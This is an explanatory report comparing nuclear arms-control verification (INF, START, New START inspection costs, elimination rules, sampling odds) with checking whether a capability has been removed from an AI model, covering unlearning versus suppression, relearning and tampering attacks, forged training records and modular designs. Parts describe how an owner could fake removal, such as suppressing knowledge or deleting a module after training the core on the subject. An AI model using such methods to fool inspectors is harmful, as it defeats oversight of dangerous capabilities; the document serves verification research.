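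Checking the eliminations was the cheapest part. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) put the American cost of watching all the Soviet eliminations at $15 million to $30 million, or $8,000 to $16,000 for each of the 1,846 missiles. Spread over the roughly 6,000 items that Lajoie estimated the Soviet Union had to destroy in front of inspectors, that total comes to $2,500 to $5,000 each. The actual cost may be lower, since Krass found that early forecasts of inspection costs were consistently too high.

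The cost per item was so low because the Soviet Union destroyed its missiles in batches. The United States sent 129 teams to watch, and each saw an average of 14 missiles destroyed, along with other equipment. The Congressional Budget Office assumed 10 to 15 people and 21 days per trip. Watching only one missile per trip would have cost more than ten times as much.

The On-Site Inspection Agency, which sent these teams and escorted Soviet inspectors in the United States, was small. In fiscal year 1989 it had about 200 staff and a $40 million operating budget, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on the Fiscal Year 1989 Evaluation* (1989). Krass points out that the agency's budget left out most personnel costs because the Pentagon treated military staff as free. The agency grew to 760 people by 1994 as new treaties gave it more to inspect, according to the encyclopedia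 entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

The table compares some of the main American costs.

| Activity under the INF Treaty | Cost to the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying 846 American missiles | $128 million | Krass |
| Watching the Soviet eliminations | $15 million to $30 million | Congressional Budget Office |
| One short-notice visit to a Soviet base | About $60,000 | Krass |
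| Monitoring the factories at Votkinsk and Magna | $12.4 million a year | Krass |
| Protecting communications near Magna from Soviet eavesdropping | About $100 million | Congressional Budget Office |

Watching the destruction of known missiles cost much less than making sure that nobody built more. Monitoring factories for one to two and a half years cost as much as watching the entire Soviet elimination programme, and the monitoring could continue for 13 years.

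The table leaves out satellites. The Congressional Budget Office thought the best type might cost $1.5 billion each. Governments bought them to gather military intelligence and treated their use in arms control as free. Krass estimates that if arms control accounted for a tenth of the work of the American agencies that run satellites and analyse their data, its share would be about $1 billion a year. So satellite verification is cheap only for a country that already has the satellites.

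### Five design rules

The same few rules recur in the treaty texts, and each affects at least one of the three costs.

**Inspectors need to identify an item before it is destroyed**, unless the wreckage will still show what it was, as a bomber's does. Krass describes how they did this under the Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty of 1990, which limited tanks and other non-nuclear arms. They recorded the tanks' serial numbers, left while crews cut up the tanks, and came back to match the numbers on the pieces. The treaty allowed them to watch the whole process, but the United States and other countries found this unnecessary.

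**A cut works best where repair is hardest.** A cut away from the assembly joints may take no more work than one at a joint, but it forces the owner to replace the part. On a solid-fuel missile, a good place to cut is the motor casing, which has to contain burning gas at high pressure. A large hole ruins it, and a welded patch would probably be too weak to trust.

**A change is easier to verify if it is visible from outside.** A satellite can photograph a bomber's severed tail, but someone has to go inside a B-52H to see that a switch is missing. Visible changes can be expensive. The Congressional Budget Office expected that cutting the missile section out of a submarine would cost $10 million to $20 million, compared with at most $250,000 for most other items under the nuclear treaties. New START let the United States disable individual launch tubes more cheaply, but Russia then said it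 could not confirm the result.

The procedure should include a **fixed waiting period**, because without one the owner could clear away the remains before anyone looked. The owner needs little more than storage space, and inspectors can delay a visit until there are several items to see.

**The procedure should prescribe the result and leave the method to the owner.** The owner knows its equipment and can pick the cheapest safe method. An inspector must be able to observe the result, such as a casing in two pieces. It is much harder to see whether a B-52H is "incapable" of nuclear use.

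### How New START cut the cost

In July 2009 the American and Russian presidents agreed that the new treaty's rules for eliminations and inspections should be "simplified, and made less costly", according to the Congressional Research Service. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* lists twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition under START I. The New START treaty had two kinds of inspection and allowed 18 visits a year.

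New START set a general test for elimination, which was that the item had to be inoperable, so that it could no longer serve as a strategic weapon. The treaty then added specific procedures for most items. It let the owner decide how to eliminate a liquid-fuel missile, but for a solid-fuel missile the owner had to do one of three things to the first stage:

- Blow it up.
- Burn out the fuel, then either cut the empty casing in two or make a hole in it at least one metre wide.
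- Wash out the fuel, then crush or flatten the casing or cut it in two.

The treaty did not require the owner to destroy the upper stages. The negotiators presumably thought destroying the first stage was enough because it is the largest and the missile cannot take off without it. Under START I, crews had to destroy every stage of a mobile missile.

Under New START, inspectors also no longer watched the destruction. The owner announced when it had finished, and the other side then had 30 days to inspect the casing. The casing had to lie in the open for 60 days, or 30 if the owner had collected several together. One visit could cover a whole collection, which mattered when visits were limited. If the owner blew up the first stage, it only had to report that it had done so, cut the missile's launch canister in two, and leave the canister in view for 60 days.

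This was easier than watching, but it provided weaker evidence. An inspector who sees a complete missile explode knows that the owner has one fewer. If the inspector finds only a ruined casing, the owner could in principle have presented a faulty casing that had never been part of a working missile and kept the real one.

New START's record-keeping rules were meant to close this gap. Every missile had a unique identifier, which the owner had to report whenever the missile moved or was due for elimination. The owner also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory, so that the other side could look for it by satellite. This notice partly replaced the permanent monitors at the factory gate.

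### Did the savings weaken verification?

Some American critics thought New START's general test for elimination was too weak. Paula DeSutter, who had run verification at the State Department under George W. Bush, wrote in *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010) that a flat tyre "would come close" to making a mobile launcher inoperable. But New START had a fixed procedure for mobile launchers, which the owner had to complete in full. The general test mattered more for liquid-fuel missiles and museum exhibits.

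DeSutter also objected that an owner could introduce a new procedure and keep using it even if the other side thought it inadequate. The treaty did allow this for silos and conversions, but not for solid-fuel missiles or mobile launchers.

DeSutter's doubts about the records and the time limits are more convincing. Each country made and applied its own identifiers, so inspectors could not rule out duplicates. She called this "verification by paint, or in a good case, nail polish". She also warned that Russia could eliminate items at several places at once, leaving inspectors too little time to see them all.

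Bryan Smith, who analysed the treaty for the Senate intelligence committee in 2010, makes a related complaint in *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020). He says that a classified report by the committee's Republicans warned of "worrisome scenarios for falsifying missile and launcher destruction". He does not describe the scenarios but recommends going back to the INF and START I procedures.

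It is hard to see what Russia would have gained by faking a missile's elimination. New START set no limit on non-deployed missiles, as Smith complains, so Russia could have declared the missile and kept it in storage. Faking the destruction of a launcher would have been more useful, because the treaty limited launchers whether or not they were deployed.

Smith's objection to dropping the factory monitors is stronger. He argues that without them the United States could not count the mobile missiles Russia was making, and that the saving was trivial. He writes that monitoring Votkinsk cost the government half as much a year as each of two Texas universities spent on football. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, pointed out that the monitors would not have caught Russia's banned cruise missile. Smith replies that the monitors' job was to count missiles at declared factories,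 and that satellites were supposed to find secret factories. Long before New START, Krass doubted that permanent monitoring was worth about ten times the cost of a year's short-notice inspections.

New START's supporters argued that verification should match what a treaty limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) says that negotiators designed START I's elaborate rules for Cold War conditions, and that the cheating they feared had since become even less plausible. It also says that satellites and other national technical means had improved, whereas DeSutter called the American system "broken". The Association's *Latest Critique of New START Verification Misses Mark* (2010) replied to DeSutter that the new inspections were more efficient because inspectors could check both a missile's warheads and the base's declared numbers in one visit. It did not answer her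 points about elimination.

Even Smith concedes that Russia appeared to be complying in 2020, though he adds that nobody could be sure. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes going further than New START by replacing on-site inspectors with "cooperative technical means".

### How many items do inspectors need to see?

Once inspectors check remains instead of watching the work, they can also choose to check only some of them. Suppose that a country declares 100 eliminations, of which five are false, and inspectors check 20 at random. A given false item escapes if it is among the 80 that nobody checks. If it does, the next one has to be among the remaining 79 unchecked items out of 99, and so on. The chance that all five escape is:

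80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

The inspectors have about a 68% chance of finding at least one false elimination if five are false, but only a 20% chance if one is. To have a 95% chance, they would need to check 45 items if five were false and 95 if only one was.

The number of items inspectors check matters more than the total. If a country declared 1,000 eliminations and 50 were false, checking 20 at random would give about a 65% chance of finding at least one false one. Spreading the cheating over time doesn't help the country much. If it faked one of 100 eliminations each year and inspectors checked 20 of them, it would run a 20% risk of being caught each year, or 67% over five years.

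These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false item they see. If they recognised only half, the 68% in the first example would fall to about 41%. The inspectors must also choose which items to check after the owner has finished, while all the remains are still there. Otherwise the owner could properly destroy only the items it expected them to check. DeSutter's worry about simultaneous eliminations matters for the same reason, because inspectors cannot sample items they cannot reach in time.

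Sampling is enough when a country would have to cheat many times to gain anything important, as under a ceiling of several hundred launchers. Even a 20% risk of exposure may deter a government from keeping one extra launcher under such a ceiling. Under a total ban, or when each item is very dangerous, inspectors need to see every item, as they did with the INF missiles. DeSutter argued that cheating also becomes more dangerous as arsenals shrink, which would mean inspectors had to check a larger share of what remains.

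Sampling also works better when one bad item is itself a violation, as a fake elimination is. Smith points out that an extra warhead on one missile, by contrast, did not prove that Russia had exceeded New START's overall limit of 1,550. He also considers the ten warhead inspections a year too few to show that Russia was within the limit. He is right, but the inspections were more useful than he suggests. If Russia had misreported the warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had about a 65% chance of exposing at least one false report.

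### What do these methods depend on?

The procedures work because of the weapons themselves as well as the rules the negotiators wrote. Missiles, silos and bombers are few enough to list one by one, so each country could keep a running count of the other's. A small agency could follow even the 6,000 Soviet items under the INF Treaty.

Missiles and bombers are also large. An inspector can measure an SS-20 missile with a tape measure, and its owner needs a building or a long canister to hide it, while a warhead is much easier to hide.

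New silos and missiles take a long time to build. A country that started to replace its silos the day after destroying them would need months, and developing a new type of missile can take years, so the other side has time to notice and respond. It would have much less if the owner could restore the weapon in a few hours.

Finally, a missile is much harder to copy than a document. Neither the INF Treaty nor START I required the owner to destroy a missile's technical drawings, and both countries still knew how to build the missiles afterwards. But turning a drawing into a missile takes a factory, skilled workers and a lot of money. If the Soviet Union could have copied an SS-20 as easily as its drawings, inspectors could not have worked out how many were left by watching the eliminations at Kapustin Yar.

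## Why is removing a capability from an AI model harder to inspect?

An AI model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy exactly. Nobody can yet work out from the numbers everything the model can do. Most methods for removing knowledge from a model only suppress it, and researchers have restored much of it with a little further training. Writers on AI governance who have studied nuclear verification mostly recommend tracking chips and data centres instead of inspecting models.

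### Why is there no obvious place to cut?

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers used in the calculation are its weights. To train a network, developers run a small batch of examples through it, measure how wrong the outputs are, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this a huge number of times. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which researchers often use in experiments, has about eight billion weights.

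Nobody chooses which weights store which knowledge. One fact can affect many weights, and the same weights contribute to answers on unrelated subjects. Soviet crews knew which part of an SS-20 truck raised the missile, but a developer who wants to remove chemistry from a network has no list of the weights involved. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do, may eventually provide one, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the field cannot yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive.

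Knowledge also has no clear boundaries. If developers remove the fact that Marie Curie was born in Poland, but the model can still state that she was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw is in Poland, it can infer the removed fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore scores a method by whether it also breaks these chains of supporting facts. But breaking the chain in this example would require removing one of the two remaining facts, which developers may have wanted to keep. A skill such as programming presumably depends on far more supporting knowledge than a single fact does.

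### Which conditions for cheap verification fail?

The most serious problem is that models are easy to copy. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Inspectors who watch an owner alter one copy cannot tell whether another copy still has the capability. Unlike a hidden missile, which needed a building and slowly deteriorated, a hidden file takes up almost no space and will work as well in ten years as it does today.

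Removing a capability from a model also leaves no visible damage. The altered file has the same size and format, with slightly different numbers. Inspectors could identify the exact file from its hash, more reliably than a missile from a painted serial number. But any change to the file changes the hash, whether or not it removed the capability.

Inspectors have to run the model to see what it does, and a test shows only what the model did on that test. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower limit on the worst the model can produce. Nobody can try every input, because there are more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. An inspector who checks a random 20 of 100 destroyed missiles can calculate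 the chance of missing a fake, but asking a model 20 questions doesn't allow the same calculation, because the questions are not a random sample from a known list of ways to bring out the capability.

The owner may also control the answers a model gives inspectors. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes experiments in which image classifiers passed output tests about 97% of the time, although their internal representations of the images had not changed. The paper's proposed check, which compares the internal activity of the original and altered models, was about 95% to 99% accurate. To use it, inspectors would need access to both models and would have to trust the equipment that ran them, as they would with the information barriers proposed for warheads.

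### Suppression and removal

Unlearning resembles what the treaties called conversion, because the owner wants to remove one capability and keep using the rest of the model. Deleting every copy of a model would be equivalent to elimination.

Researchers distinguish between removing knowledge from a model and suppressing it, which means making it harder to bring out. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly. For example, if a developer has truly removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from those of a model that had originally learned 1949. If anyone can recover the right year from the weights, the developer did not remove the fact.

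Suppression can look just like removal in a test. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that small changes near a network's output can ruin its test scores while leaving its internal features intact. This is like taking the nuclear switch out of a B-52H and leaving the rest of the aircraft unchanged. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classifies most methods that adjust the weights by training as suppression and describes true forgetting in large language models as an open problem.

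Some unlearning methods mathematically guarantee that the result is close to a model retrained without the data. But according to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), most of these methods require the training error to be convex, which roughly means shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The training error of a deep neural network is not convex.

Developers can also produce good evidence of deletion while keeping the knowledge. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven unlearning methods against four requirements, which were to forget well, keep other abilities, hide which data had been deleted and give the provider evidence of the deletion. No method met all four. The paper's own addition improved the results, but it uses the original model to draft each answer and rejects drafts that contain the deleted material. Because the original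 weights stay in use, this would count as suppression under an arms control agreement.

### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger tested whether a model still held suppressed knowledge after unlearning. They divided a set of facts into five groups of 157 questions, chosen so that knowing some answers would not help with the others. After applying unlearning to all five groups, they retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. If the model then answered the fifth group correctly, the answers must still have been in its weights, because the retraining had not supplied them.

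They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, using knowledge from its original training, such as the years of twentieth-century events. On the fifth group, the retrained models scored at least 88% as well as the original model did after the same retraining, so unlearning had left most of the knowledge in the model.

Deeb and Roger also checked whether the test could find knowledge that was certainly present. They taught a model invented birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

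A model that passes the test may still contain the facts, each hidden separately in a way that retraining on other facts does not undo. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so Deeb and Roger say it does not cover a capability such as coding.

The choice of facts also affects how well unlearning appears to work. When the researchers added invented birthdays to a model through extra training and then unlearned them, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar difference in models that handle both images and text, where added knowledge collapsed much faster than knowledge from the original training. An owner who demonstrated a method on added facts would therefore make it look better than it is.

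### How much came back?

In a larger comparison in 2025, Che and colleagues applied eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology to 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways. Five of these used only prompts, and six changed the model's weights or internal activity. The table shows scores on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give about 25%, and a separate score for general conversation.

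| Model | Before recovery attempts | Best result with prompts | Best result after changing the model | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

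An inspector who could only question the model would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed almost everything, but no more than 16 steps of further training showed otherwise. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Only tamper attack resistance withstood the training well, but those models had difficulty writing fluently, so the owner would have lost most of what the conversion was supposed to save.

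The results also suggest that inspectors could use retraining to check whether a capability has been removed. On 64 of the 65 models, retraining recovered at least as much of the capability as the best of the five prompt methods. Inspectors who could retrain a copy of a model would therefore get a more cautious estimate of what remains than they could from prompts alone. They would need access to the weights, which the owner might refuse for the same reasons that governments hide warhead designs.

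*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) helps explain these results. It finds that existing methods mainly alter the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. The paper's method alters minor patterns instead, and retraining restored less of the removed knowledge.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) compared deliberate and accidental recovery on a small test model. Training directly on a suppressed secret restored it in one to three steps, while the unedited model needed two steps to reach the same level. Fifty steps of unrelated training did not restore it. Suppression may therefore be enough to prevent accidental recovery, but a treaty has to account for an owner who deliberately tries to restore the capability.

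Suppressing knowledge while the model is first being trained may work better. *DETER* (2026) tried this with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. At every model size, this suppression scored more than twice as high on the study's measure of resistance to fine-tuning (further training on a chosen subject) as either filtering out medical documents or unlearning afterwards. The models had up to one billion weights, about an eighth as many as Llama 3 8B.

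No removal method can stop an owner from teaching a model the subject again from scratch, just as the treaties left both countries able to build new missiles. A reasonable standard is that restoring the capability should take about as much work as teaching it to a similar model that never had it. Most of the methods Che and colleagues tested probably fall far short of this standard.

### Can the weights prove that data were deleted?

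Some unlearning research addresses a different problem: how to check whether an owner has removed the influence of particular training data, for example after a privacy request. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an inspector cannot tell this from the weights alone, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

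Removing a capability from an AI model is harder to inspect because each training step averages the changes that the examples in a batch would make. Suppose the three examples in a batch would move a certain weight by 2, 4 and 6 units. The step moves it by the average, 4. Three other examples that would move it by 3, 4 and 5 units have the same effect, so nobody can tell from the new weight which batch the developer used.

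A real network has to match on all its weights at once, but large batches make this easier because their averages vary less. If *b* is the number of examples in a batch and *σ*² measures how much the effects of single examples vary, the chance that a batch's average is at least a distance *ε* from the overall average is at most:

*σ*² / (*b* × *ε*²)

With *σ*² = 1 and *ε* = 0.1, that is at most 10% for a batch of 1,000 examples and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Two large batches from the same source will therefore usually have similar effects, even if they share no examples.

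Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 examples, they could replace a batch containing a given example with one that did not, and the resulting weights differed by a distance of only about one millionth. A dishonest owner could use such swaps to forge a training record and claim to have unlearned the example without changing the model. The researchers concluded that an owner can only offer evidence of having followed a suitable procedure, which outsiders would have to audit.

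Later papers dispute how well forging would work in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing forgeries leave errors often at least thousands of times larger than the small differences between computers' results, so a verifier who repeated the steps could detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, suitable substitute data are extremely rare. But both papers are about catching a false training record, and neither makes it possible to read a model's history from its final weights.

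The forging result matters less for capability removal than it might seem, because a forger leaves the weights almost or entirely unchanged. The capability is therefore still there, and a relearning test could find it. Even proof that an owner had deleted certain documents would not show that the capability was gone, because the model could have learned the same things from other documents.

An agreement on capabilities would need to establish what a model can do now, regardless of the data used to train it. The weights and the software that runs them determine this. Inspectors have no reliable way to work out a model's capabilities from them, though better research could provide one. No instrument could recover training history that the weights do not record.

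### What have AI governance writers learned from nuclear verification?

The most detailed comparison is *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which finds that the strongest verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty and the two START treaties, had no known major failures. That finding is a little generous to the INF system, given the 72 undeclared SS-23s.

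Baker is cautiously optimistic about checking AI rules, but only those on training large models with thousands of specialised chips. He argues that the main difficulties would be no worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control. This depends on preparations, including secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and a limited early system that governments could later strengthen. He chose chips because algorithms and data are harder to track, so his optimism does not extend to checking whether someone has removed a capability from a finished model.

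Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on the practice of the IAEA, which checks that a country's declarations are correct and complete. For unlearning, a relearning test can help show that a declaration about one copy of a model is correct, but it cannot show that the owner has declared every copy.

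*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance.

The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also reports doubts that AI verification could be as robust as nuclear verification. It describes a lesson Hickey (2024) drew from the INF Treaty, that developers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Inspectors could tell an SS-25 from an SS-20 by measuring it, but there is no comparable difference between an ordinary model with a dangerous capability and a copy without that capability.

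## Can a model be built so that a capability can be cut out of it?

A model can be built so that a capability can be at least partly cut out of it. Researchers have trained language models that keep much of their knowledge of a chosen subject in one part of the network, which the developer can later delete. Inspectors could use hashes to confirm that the part is gone and that the rest of the model is unchanged. But hashes cannot show whether the rest of the model also learned the subject, and some designs are much better than others at preventing that.

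### Splitting the training data

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposed an early design for deleting single records, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the data into separate sets called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. The models exchange no information during training.

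Suppose a company splits a million customer records into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains a separate model on each. When a customer asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model that learned from that record, which takes about 5% of the original work. The company can reduce this further by feeding in each shard as ten slices and saving a copy of the model before each slice. Deleting a record in the eighth slice then means repeating only the last three slices, which is 1.5% of the original work if every slice takes equally long.

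SISA does not suit a subject that comes up throughout the data. If *n* documents on the subject are scattered at random across 20 shards, the chance that a given shard contains none is (19/20)<sup>*n*</sup>. Ten documents fall in about eight shards on average, and 100 fall in nearly all of them, so the company would have to retrain almost everything. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists simultaneous deletion requests in several shards among SISA's limitations.

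The company could put every document on the subject in one shard, but each model would still learn from only a twentieth of the data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA stays accurate on simple tasks but has to be combined with other methods on complex ones. Later designs train most of the network on all the data and isolate only the part the developer may want to delete.

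### Steering knowledge into one part of the network

Training adjusts each weight by following the gradient, which shows how the error changes as that weight changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, blocked or weakened some of the adjustments, depending on the text the model was learning from. Their method for removing a capability has three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons, the small units that make up a network, to some of its layers.
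2. **Route.** Train the network from scratch. When the text is about the chosen subject, let the new neurons learn from it, and reduce or block learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

The researchers first tried this on a model with 28 million parameters (weights), removing what it had learned from children's stories that mentioned trees or forests. When they had labelled every such story, the resulting model resisted relearning only about as well as one treated with ordinary unlearning, after they accounted for the general damage the method did. A model that had never been trained on those stories resisted best.

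They also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and steered what it learned from 20 words linked to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons worsened the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than its predictions of biology text. After the repair, and after retraining on two biology documents, the error on biology text was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. Most of the initial effect was therefore lost, but some of the removal lasted.

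*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) gives a likely reason for the general damage. When training forced memorised text into separate neurons, the remaining neurons came to depend on them and worked less well once they were removed. The remaining neurons also learned more slowly, because they did not learn from the separated text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this dependence by switching off the removable part for some of the training. Their largest model had 254 million parameters and learned from Wikipedia. They reserved no more than about 3% of each layer for biology and sorted the articles into three groups:

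- Articles labelled as biology changed only the biology part.
- A tenth of the other articles trained the rest of the network with the biology part switched off.
- The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual.

After the researchers deleted the biology part of the model, it needed 350 steps of further training to return to a normal level in biology. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350 steps, while one treated with ordinary unlearning needed only 50. The 350 steps used about 92 million tokens of biology text, two-thirds of the roughly 137 million in the original training set. Part of this resistance to relearning may be because the model was slightly weaker overall. Its general knowledge was about what ordinary training would have achieved with 5% less computing.

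### Separating documents instead of subjects

Ghosal and colleagues' own design assigns each repeated document a few neurons, called memorization sinks, that are active only when the model trains on that document. The other neurons are shared across all documents. Details found in only one document tend to stay in its sinks, because training on other text keeps overwriting them in the shared neurons.

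They tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters that had memorised stories repeated in the training data. Switching off the sinks closed more than half of the gap between how well the model predicted the repeated stories and how well it predicted new ones. Its general predictions were as good as an ordinary model's.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), the same researchers trained a model with one billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles and could switch off the sinks for any one article. In another model of the same size, they treated the seven Harry Potter books as a single source. With that source switched off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as one that had never seen them, whereas ten training steps undid ordinary unlearning. Average scores on four general tests were 56.0% for this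 kind of model and 55.5% for an ordinary one.

This is useful for copyright or privacy requests but poorly suited to removing most capabilities. The design is meant to keep anything that several sources teach, so removing one virology paper would leave the virology that other papers also cover. To remove virology, a developer would have to define the whole subject as one source before training.

The Wikipedia model also has no separate block to delete for each article. Each article uses 100 of the 8,000 sink neurons in a layer, so about 75,000 articles share each neuron. Switching off an article's sink neurons leaves all the weights in the file, and deleting those neurons would also remove a little of what the model learned from many other articles.

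### Leaving out a separately trained expert

Many current models are a "mixture of experts". Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Deleting an expert from an ordinary model of this kind would not neatly remove a subject. Ghosal and colleagues cite research showing that experts generally specialise in syntax rather than meaning.

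In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) instead trained experts separately on different owners' data, building models with up to 37 billion parameters. Each owner starts from a shared public model, keeps it frozen and trains only a new expert. The developer then combines the experts without training them together, and can leave any of them out. A model without an owner's expert was never trained on that owner's data, so it should take about as long to relearn what was removed as any similar model that lacked those data would take to learn it.

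Deleting an expert can still leave a trace of its owner's data elsewhere in the model. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that FlexOlmo's router stores an average calculated from each owner's private text, so the owner's entry in the router must be deleted too.

Removing a capability is harder when weights have been averaged. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes a way to merge models by keeping some parts as separate experts and averaging the others. Suppose five models have the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for one weight, which average 6. If the developer removes the last model's expert but leaves the averaged weight at 6, that model still influences the result. To remove that influence, the developer would have to change the weight to 5, the average of the other four. Inspectors with the five original files could check this by recalculating the average.

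### Larger tests in 2026

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a design that adds small modules to a model for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The models trained this way had 50 million to five billion parameters. During training, text on one of these subjects always updates that subject's module and sometimes the shared core too. In the main test, with 800 million parameters, it updated the core half the time.

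The researchers compared GRAM with filtering, in which they trained a separate model for each combination of subjects and left out the unwanted text. GRAM removed the unwanted knowledge and kept the rest almost as well as filtering did, and it resisted relearning about as well. But the relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and the researchers expect more training to restore some of the knowledge even in a filtered model. The gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew, although they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

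*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method for removing hazardous knowledge from finished models. The largest model tested had 35 billion parameters. In each layer, REX adds copies of the eight experts whose use rises most when the model processes hazardous text instead of general text. Further training moves hazardous knowledge into the copies, which the developer then deletes. The table shows multiple-choice scores for Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Guessing would score about 25%.

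| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same, after more training without the experts | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| The same, with the experts put back for that training and then deleted again | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary unlearning, then the same training | 78.3% | 82.0% |

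Deleting the experts removed less than half of the model's accuracy above chance. The cleanup step, which applied an ordinary unlearning method to the remaining parts, removed most of the rest.

Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8%, but that result requires the owner to cooperate by putting the removable experts back before training the model further. Someone with only the public version would get the 63.0%, even though this training included no life-science material. A deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge would probably recover more. Moving knowledge out of a finished model therefore seems much less reliable than keeping it separate from the start.

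### What could an inspector check?

Suppose that a developer stores the shared core and each module as separate files. An inspection could have four steps:

1. The inspectors record the hash of every file.
2. They test the model with the chosen module switched on and off, to confirm that it supplies the capability.
3. The owner deletes the module, along with any entry for it in the router.
4. The inspectors hash the remaining files and compare the results with their list.

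A model with 35 billion parameters takes up about 70 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a computer that hashes one gigabyte per second would hash all the weights in 70 seconds. The inspectors would not have to see the weights, but they would have to trust the computer that produced the hashes.

Matching hashes would show that the module is absent from this copy and that the owner has not altered the rest of the model, but not what the rest contains. An owner could train the whole model on virology, add a module with a little more virology, and then delete the module in front of inspectors, and every remaining hash would still match.

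The test in the second step might not expose this either, because the owner could have suppressed the knowledge in the core so that it seemed to depend on the module. Inspectors could check for this by retraining a copy of what remains, as in the relearning tests on ordinary models.

The designs differ in whether the shared part can learn from text the developer has labelled as belonging to the subject, and whether the developer must change the shared part after the deletion.

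| Design | Can labelled text change the shared part? | Is the shared part unchanged after the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| SISA | There is no shared part | The models for other shards are unchanged |
| Gradient routing | Yes, in some layers | No, because of the repair training |
| Selective gradient masking | No, in the biology test | Yes |
| GRAM | Yes, some of the time | Yes |
| FlexOlmo | No, it is frozen | Yes |
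| REX | Yes, during the original training | No, because of the cleanup |

Freezing is easier to verify than masking. Inspectors could record a frozen core's hash before the developer trains the virology module and check it again after the module is deleted. If the two hashes match, training the module did not change the core. In Shilov and colleagues' design, the core and the biology part train at the same time, so the core's hash keeps changing and inspectors would have to trust that the developer applied the masking.

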